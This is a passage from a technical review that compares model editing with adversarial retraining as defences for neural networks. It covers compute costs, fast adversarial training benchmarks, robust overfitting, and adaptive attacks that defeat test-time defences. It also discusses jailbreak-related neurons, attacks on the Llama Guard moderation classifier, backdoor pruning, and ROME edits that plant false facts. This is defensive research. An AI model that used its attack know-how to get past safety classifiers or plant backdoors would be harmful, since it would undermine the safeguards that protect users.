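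Some defences also add computation to every query. Permanently zeroing a head does not, but Kulkarni and Weng's neuron masks require two passes per image. If an edit saves 3 million forward passes compared with retraining but adds one pass to every query, the extra passes cancel the saving after 3 million queries. For a moderation system that checks a million comments a day, that takes three days. The robot defence of Horiba and colleagues adds much less computation per query because it uses activations that the policy computes anyway, but its detector has to run all the time.

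### Side effects of repeated edits

A second edit can undo the first, as happens with the two-weight classifier. The rank-one update from the section on editing made the input (0.05, −0.6) vulnerable, because an attacker can move it to (−0.15, −0.4), where the score is −0.31. A second update that raises this score to 0.2 changes the weights from (2.24, −0.06) to (1.81, −1.18). The adversarial input that the first update corrected, (0.1, 0.4), then scores −0.29, which is lower than its score of −0.2 before either edit.

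A wide layer has more room for separate corrections, but edits to large networks can interfere with each other. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga zeroed the two most vulnerable heads of Llama Guard 2, accuracy on adversarial texts reached 41.3%. Zeroing the third as well lowered it to 38.2%, although zeroing that head alone had raised accuracy by 20.4 points. Neddo and colleagues also caused damage by averaging separately trained patches. Although those patches were trained updates rather than edits, both results suggest that a defender should not prepare repairs independently and then combine them.

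Small losses could also add up. Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points on average, so ten successive repairs that each did the same would lower it by about 15 points. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested a long series of edits on one network against successive attacks.

Retraining can also lower clean accuracy. On Jigsaw, data augmentation lowered it by 6.1 points for BERT and 10.9 for RoBERTa, far more than zeroing two attention heads did on the same mix of comments. But a defender who retrains can include ordinary examples and all the earlier attacks in the training data, so that training optimises for all of them together. A sequence of edits can achieve the same only if each edit is explicitly designed to preserve the gains from earlier ones.

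### Faster adversarial training

Supporters of retraining can reply that it now takes less compute. Fast adversarial training, an older family of methods, replaces the many steps of PGD with one or a few. By the formula above, training with one step takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, compared with eight times as much for seven steps.

Early versions of single-step adversarial training often failed through catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness suddenly collapses during training while clean accuracy stays high. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces this on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34. Single-step training gave 86.10% clean accuracy but 0% under a strong PGD attack, and starting each attack from a random point did not prevent the collapse. With a correction called LAP, accuracy under the same attack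 was 44.64% without random starts and 46.29% with them, close to the 46.75% from two-step PGD training.

Adversarial training on Jigsaw may have failed in a similar way. RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarial texts collapsed in the second epoch, while its accuracy on clean texts stayed above 93%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the collapse to the bottleneck heads, but it could also come from a known weakness of single-step training. Testing a method that corrects this weakness would help decide between the two explanations.

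Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same code, network and training schedule, without extra data. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs each. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights during training. The last three methods in the table add different safeguards to single-step training.

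| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| Single step | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| Single step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 30 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |

LIET was 2.7 times as fast as PGD training and lost only half a point of robust accuracy. Random starts alone were unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs. The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so some collapses may not appear in its results. A defender who uses these methods should choose which version to keep in the same way.

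### Attacking fewer examples

Another way to save computation is to use adversarial training only on vulnerable images. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) found these images with a simple attack that slightly changes every pixel and adds a few grid lines. They used adversarial training on this subset and ordinary training on the whole data set. Combined with an existing fast method on ImageNet, this made training 1.2 times as fast with a marginal loss of robustness.

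Feng, Fan and Sun (2025), in *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure each example's vulnerability by its margin and filter the data accordingly, since examples far from the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. They report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the method was up to 76% more efficient than the best fast methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy. A 43-minute run would take about 10 minutes if this means that training time falls by 76%, or about 25 minutes if it means that training is 1.76 times as fast.

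Attacking fewer examples does not always save a proportional amount of time. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Underutilized GPU* (2025) points out that data reduction methods save almost no time when a batch is already too small to keep the processor busy, because a fixed overhead takes up most of the attack's running time.

### Attacking fewer layers

Attacking a late layer takes less compute than attacking the input, because each step runs through only part of the network. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a method called SMAAT. If the network has n layers and the attack starts at layer l, each step passes through n − l + 1 layers. In a 12-layer network, ten steps at the last layer therefore take less compute than one step at the input.

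SMAAT chooses which layer to perturb by intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables that can describe a layer's activations. If this number is small compared with the number of neurons, a perturbation is more likely to push the activations away from the patterns that ordinary inputs produce. Altinisik and colleagues argue that training on such perturbations improves robustness most. In BERT and RoBERTa, SMAAT selects the last layer, perturbs the summary of the text that reaches the classification layer, freezes everything before that point, and trains the rest.

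On Yelp reviews, BERT's reported average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 8.0% to 75.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%. The best alternative with results for all three attacks reached 36.1%. The frozen layers pass on the same information as before, so the whole gain must come from changing the classification layer. The new layer may give such extreme scores that the attacks can no longer identify which substitutions help, so the defence needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

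The two versions of the work report different savings. The 2024 version says that SMAAT needs only 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training and is about three times as fast. According to the abstract of the published version, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%, which would make it at most 1.5 times as fast. The larger saving fits the description of the method better, since an attack on the last layer takes so little computation. In their conference slides, Altinisik and colleagues say that a ten-step attack makes standard training ten times as long, and that SMAAT adds no overhead.

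SMAAT saves no computation for image models or for language models such as Llama, because it selects their first layer and so becomes ordinary adversarial training. Training such models against attacks on only the last layer left them about as vulnerable as standard training did. SMAAT is a mixed defence by the definitions used here, since it uses a diagnosis to restrict both the attack and the update. Its savings on other models are therefore evidence both that adversarial training now takes less computation and that locating the layer to attack can help reduce it.

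### When each approach costs less

The compute needed for editing and retraining is comparable only at the same level of robustness. On ToxiGen, zeroing two of RoBERTa's heads corrected about half as many adversarial texts as data augmentation did, so using less compute would not be enough to make editing the better choice. For image classifiers, Kulkarni and Weng's masks added at most 3 points to networks that had already undergone adversarial training. None of the edits described here gave an ordinarily trained image classifier the 50% accuracy under AutoAttack that LIET achieves in 43 minutes. Editing alone may not be able to reach that level, and the compute it would need is unknown.

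Editing is likely to take fewer resources than retraining when the weakness is narrow and the defender can locate it with a few examples or a gradient-based method. Backdoors are the clearest case, especially if the defender has an image containing the trigger. The savings grow with the size of the network and its original training set, provided the edit is permanent and the defender doesn't have to repeat it often. Editing can also be the only practical option for someone who has the weights of a large model but not the data or hardware to retrain it.

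Retraining is likely to cost less when many attacks exploit different units and one training run can cover them all. It also has an advantage when the network is small, when ablation would have to test thousands of units, or when the edit would slow down a heavily used system. If a developer already retrains the network regularly, the defence adds only the computation for the attacks. Using a single attack step roughly doubles the computation for the run, and attacking only the most vulnerable examples can reduce this increase.

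## Whether protection extends to new inputs and new attacks

A defender has less work to repeat if a defence also stops attacks that played no part in building it. Supporters of retraining and of editing both claim that their approach generalises, but the word can mean three different things. Let f be the defended network, and let δ_S(x, g) be the change that an attack finds when it searches the perturbation set S for a way to make a network g misclassify x. A test then measures the accuracy

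$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f\left(x+\delta_S(x,g)\right)=y\right]$$

A defence generalises to new inputs if this accuracy stays high for inputs x that the defender did not use. It generalises to new kinds of attack if accuracy stays high when S changes, for example from small changes in every pixel to large changes in a few. It withstands an adaptive attacker if accuracy stays high when g is the defended network itself and the attacker designs the search around the defence.

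A defence can generalise to new inputs, new attacks or new networks without generalising to the others. Furniturewala and Zubiaga ranked attention heads on half of their adversarial texts and zeroed them on the other half, so their test used new inputs but the same attack and network. Researchers who edit facts in language models use "generalisation" even more narrowly. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines it as the share of reworded questions that receive the edited answer.

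### Why robustness can require more data

The case for retraining rests partly on a theorem about new inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples ordinary and robust learning need in a simple model. Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input x has d coordinates drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the mean of its class:

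$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^{*},\ \sigma^{2}I),\qquad \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$$

The learner averages the product yx of each training example's label and input, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. A single example is enough for an error rate of at most 1% on clean inputs. If an attacker may change each of the d input coordinates by up to ε, the same method reaches a robust error of 1% with about ε²√d examples (up to a constant, and for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼). No other method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is little better than always giving the same answer.

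A calculation with d = 10,000, a mean of 1 in every coordinate, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25 shows where the difference comes from. In a classifier trained on one example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. On new inputs from the positive class, the noise mostly cancels out. The average score is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

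As the first section showed, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise does not cancel out in that sum. The average absolute weight is about 4.07, so the score can fall by about 10,200, enough to fool the classifier on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging four examples halves the noise and lowers the average absolute weight to about 2.15. The attacker can then lower the score by only 5,400, and the robust error falls well below 1%.

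Four examples are not many, but the number grows with the square root of d if the noise grows as the model allows. The theorem does not specify the constants, so a defender cannot use it to calculate how many photographs to collect. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, adds that robust models need many parameters, which is consistent with the failure of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks.

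The theorem also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding removes the perturbation. The pixels in images of handwritten digits are mostly black or white. Adding a similar rounding step to a network trained on these images made it almost as robust as the best defences at ε = 0.1. For such data, changing the architecture can replace adding more examples.

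On CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs, an adversarially trained network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The gap between training and test accuracy was small for images of digits.

### Images without labels

Labelling is often the expensive part of collecting data, and robustness turns out to need few additional labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a procedure called robust self-training:

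1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

In the Gaussian model, this closes the gap. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for a reasonable ordinary classifier, robust learning needs about n₀ε²√(d/n₀) examples, but all the additional ones can be unlabelled. The first classifier's mistakes do little harm. If it labels two-thirds of the examples correctly, the signal in the averaged weights shrinks to 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of its full size but still points in the right direction, while the noise averages out.

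Irrelevant images are a bigger problem. If only a share α of the unlabelled data is relevant to the task, the defender needs 1/α times as many relevant images. When half of the data is irrelevant, the defender needs twice as many relevant images, or four times as many images in total.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10. Their model reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Ordinary training on the same data gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the additional images improved robust accuracy only when combined with training on attacked images.

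The team removed the labels from 531,000 photographs of house numbers to measure how much the labels mattered. Adding the unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) supports the same conclusion with theory and experiments.

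### Robust overfitting

Longer training does not make up for a lack of data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarial training eventually makes a network less robust on new images, even though the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. The paper calls this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate and then declined until training ended.

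The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy. The attacker could change each pixel by up to four brightness levels on ImageNet and eight on the other datasets.

| Data set | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping plain PGD training at its best point gave a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% for TRADES. Much of the progress that researchers had credited to newer algorithms therefore came from choosing when to stop. Rice and colleagues chose that point using the test images, so a defender who has to use separate held-out images may do slightly worse.

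Penalties on large weights and standard ways of varying the training images did not improve on early stopping. The one exception was adding unlabelled data, which sometimes gave a more robust network, although results varied widely between epochs. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' explanation that the training set is too small for robust learning.

### Robustness to changes outside the training attack

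These results all concern new inputs under the kind of attack used in training. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss over changes in S, so it does not directly optimize robustness to changes outside S.

A linear classifier shows why protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. When the attacker can change every coordinate, how far the score can fall depends on the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker can change only one coordinate, but by a larger amount ε′, the score can fall by ε′ times the largest absolute weight. Training against the first attack favours a small sum, but one weight can still be large.

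With the weights (2, 0) from the second section, the input (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.6 and is safe when each coordinate can change by 0.2. An attacker who can instead change a single coordinate by 0.4 can lower the score to −0.2. With weights (1, 1), the input would score 0.5, and neither attack could lower it below 0.1.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested whether fine-tuning an image transformer on one kind of altered image improves its accuracy on another. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 10,000 images with either blur or random noise, at three strengths each, and tested them on 1,000 new images. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy images. Fine-tuning on noise did little for accuracy on blurred images. Neither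 noticeably changed accuracy on unaltered images.

The experiment covers new kinds of change to images but not adaptive attackers. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, nobody searched for the worst blur or noise for a particular image. The result is still a warning for data-centric defences, because a network whose protection against blur does not extend to noise is unlikely to do better against noise chosen to fool it.

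Gao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network and found that the correct class emerged in earlier layers after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders near the end of the network to compare the features of each image with those of its blurred version. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. The network may therefore have learned to make better use of existing features on blurred images without learning features that resist changes in general. The comparison covers only one layer, so other parts of the network could have changed more.

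Protection from training sometimes transfers between similar changes. With the geometric masks of Zimmerli and colleagues, it extended to new shapes but not to new colours.

A defender who retrains a network can add more kinds of change to the training data, as Neddo and colleagues did with their successive patches. This works for attacks that the defender has thought of, but it cannot guarantee protection against others.

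### One edit for many attacks

Editing would avoid this problem if different attacks exploited the same units. A defender could then use one attack to find those units, and changing them would also stop attacks the defender had never seen.

Several earlier results support the idea of shared units. Shi and colleagues found neurons common to three kinds of jailbreak, and Yu and colleagues linked four kinds of jailbreak to the same refusal direction. Neuron-level Inverse Perturbation relies on a similar pattern in image classifiers.

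Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found that imperceptible changes to an image disturb the later layers of image transformers most. Their defence, which needs no fine-tuning, reached 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples. But finding that disturbances are concentrated in the later layers is much weaker evidence that protection will extend to new inputs and attacks than finding that they affect the same units, because a disturbance can grow from layer to layer by many routes.

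Attacks on a model's weights provide a more direct test. ROME, a well-known method that edits one layer, can plant a false fact in an open language model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a single sparse mask that undoes such edits. Trained on a small set of edits, the mask reversed more than 80% of them and 70% of edits to facts it had not been trained on. Its protection therefore extended to new attacks, but these were the same kind of attack with different planted facts.

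The same result shows a weakness in using this kind of edit as a defence. If a mask can bring back the original fact, the edit never erased it, so an attacker with access to the weights might restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove in this way.

Shared units are also weaker evidence than they seem. An attack searches for the change that raises the loss most, so different attacks on the same network will tend to exploit the same weakness even if there are many others. In the original two-weight classifier, with weights (2, −1), an attacker who can change only one coordinate will always choose the first, because its weight is larger in magnitude. If the defender removes the first unit, the attacker can change the second coordinate instead.

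One way to look for other routes before editing is to attack the network while discouraging any change in the located units U*:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\sum_{u\in U^{*}}\left(a_u(x+\delta)-a_u(x)\right)^2$$

Here λ sets how strongly the search avoids disturbing those units. If the attack still succeeds with their activations close to normal, an edit to U* might not stop it. If the attack fails, the search may have been too weak, so the defender still has to test the edited network by attacking it.

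### Strong attacks on run-time defences

Attackers have found other ways to get past many defences that work while the network is running. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine such defences for image classifiers, all of which run computation on each input to repair it or adjust the network. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, or by two for the defence that adds offsets to activations.

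| What the defence does | Part changed | Earlier test | Test by Croce and colleagues | Same network without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | Network | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adds offsets to activations | Network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | Input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
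| Makes outputs agree on altered copies of the image | Input | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Uses a detector trained with the classifier | Input | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Uses a detector trained on a finished classifier | Input | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores relations between images | Input | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | Input | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

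In every row, the stronger attack removed more than half of the apparent gain over the same network without the defence. None of the five defences built on a robust network improved it, and four made it worse. The last defence in the table kept a substantial gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but this is well below what adversarial training achieves.

The defence that adds offsets is the most relevant to editing. It assumes that an attack disturbs the activations more at each successive layer, similar to what Islam and colleagues found. For each input, it computes offsets that pull the activations back towards patterns typical of ordinary images. Its designers reported 50% accuracy and argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute.

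Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy on adversarial examples made on the undefended network. They then treated the computed offsets as constants and computed the gradient through the rest of the network. This approximation reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%. The attacker could succeed without preventing the correction, by finding images that the network misclassified despite it.

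The problem with the stable-layer defence was simpler. Its designers had tested it mostly on clean images. They transferred the images from an AutoAttack run on a network that was already robust, and AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network. When Croce and colleagues instead used the altered images with the highest loss, the added layer lowered accuracy slightly.

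A supporter of editing can point out that seven of the nine defences change the input, and that neither of the other two locates units responsible for a weakness. Kulkarni and Weng's masks do select units, and they kept a small gain under an adaptive evaluation. A permanently edited network also has no run-time repair to obscure its gradients, so it is easier to evaluate with standard attacks, though it is not necessarily more robust.

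### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

A different objection is that an edit can produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, make this argument about methods that edit facts in language models. They compare editing with an adversarial attack that aims for a particular answer t. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the input, and the editor for a small change Δ to the weights:

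$$f_\theta(x+\delta)=t\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)=t$$

Attacks succeed by exploiting patterns unrelated to the input's meaning. Liu and colleagues suspect that edits also exploit such patterns, because editing methods search for the place where a change most effectively produces the new answer. This search does not teach the model when not to give that answer.

To test this, the team changed 2,000 facts per data set and asked about them in negated form. One edit, for example, changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A model that has learned this should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The team also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and asking the ordinary question. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the target answer after edits with MEMIT, a method that can change many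 facts at once.

| Data set | Ordinary edit, ordinary question | Ordinary edit, negated question | Negated edit, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

On three of the four data sets, adding "not" to the questions made little difference to the model's answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four data sets, but this is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, where the model rarely gave the target answer to negated questions. They also report no negation scores for unedited models, so part of the failure could come from a weakness with negation that the models already had before editing.

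In the second test, which avoids negation, the model is asked whether the new fact is true. After MEMIT edits on Multi-Counterfact, the Llama model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time but accepted the matching statement as true only 64.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%.

Other researchers have found that standard tests overstate how well edits work. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues measured a 38.5% success rate in realistic question answering, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) likewise concludes that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how well edits generalise.

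None of these studies tests a defence against adversarial examples, and the comparison is limited because editing a fact makes the model give a chosen answer, whereas zeroing a unit only removes an influence. But a defensive edit can still simply bias the model towards one answer, as when zeroing two heads pushed the Jigsaw toxicity classifier towards "non-toxic". A defender can check for this with inputs whose correct answer is the one the attack was trying to produce. These inputs serve the same purpose as negated questions.

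Retraining can also teach a network shortcuts, since the networks trained with Data-centric Robust Learning probably learned to use the perturbations as clues to the correct answer. Shortcuts are therefore a problem for any method that rewards correct answers on a narrow set of examples.

One remedy is to include counterexamples when making the edit. *ALOE* (2026) describes an editing method that learns a score s for how well a prompt matches each edit. Its training data contain rewordings of the edited request, x⁺, and prompts that should not trigger the edit, x⁻, with the requirement

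$$s(x^-)+m<s(x^+)$$

where m is a safety margin. The training data also include prompts about the same subject but a different relation, such as an actress's birthplace instead of her mother tongue. These are harder to tell apart than random prompts. A defender could add negated questions in the same way, but the method would then depend on how well the constructed data covered the cases that matter, which is also the main difficulty with retraining.

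### Which defences have faced a new attack

Both arguments require the same test. Once the defence is complete, a tester has to mount a new attack on the defended network, using knowledge of the defence and a kind of input change that was not used to build it. The tester should also use new inputs and run the same attack on the undefended network for comparison.

The table shows the most demanding test described here for several defences. An attack counts as new in kind if the defender did not use that kind of change to train the network or locate units.

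| Defence | Approach | Fresh attack on the defended network | New kind of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Data-centric | Yes | No | 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Adversarial training with artificial images | Data-centric | Yes | No | 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Data-centric Robust Learning | Data-centric | Yes | No | 1.91% accuracy after 2,500 queries per image |
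| Latent adversarial training of all weights | Data-centric | Yes | Yes | Attack success falls from 97% to 14% |
| Circuit-guided training | Mixed | Yes | Yes | Attack success falls from 97% to 33% |
| Neuron masks | Model-centric | Yes | No | Gain of 0.8 to 3.0 points |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Model-centric | No | Yes | Backdoor success of 0.3% to 4.0% |
| Zeroed attention heads | Model-centric | No | No | 29.78% and 73.14% of known failures corrected |
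| SHARPEN | Model-centric | No | No | Attack success reduced by 95.0% on CIFAR-10 |

Latent adversarial training and circuit-guided training come closest to passing. Both train the model against changes to its internal activations, and both were then tested against an attack that adds tokens to the text. However, this attack was a general method, not one designed to target the defence.

ReFAT was also tested on jailbreaks that differed from the attack simulated in its training, but the test that targeted its mechanism most directly used the same kind of attack as the training.

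Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which uses no attack data, provides the best evidence here that an edit can generalise to new kinds of attack, although none of the backdoor attackers prepared for pruning. No edit in the table has faced an attack that was both fresh and of a new kind.

The toxicity classifiers would be well suited to the missing test. A researcher could locate and zero the heads as before, then run the same synonym attack, such as TextFooler, against the edited, retrained and original classifiers, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If the attack succeeded as often on the edited classifier as on the original, the heads would not have been a bottleneck for attacks in general, even if the edit had corrected many of the old adversarial texts.
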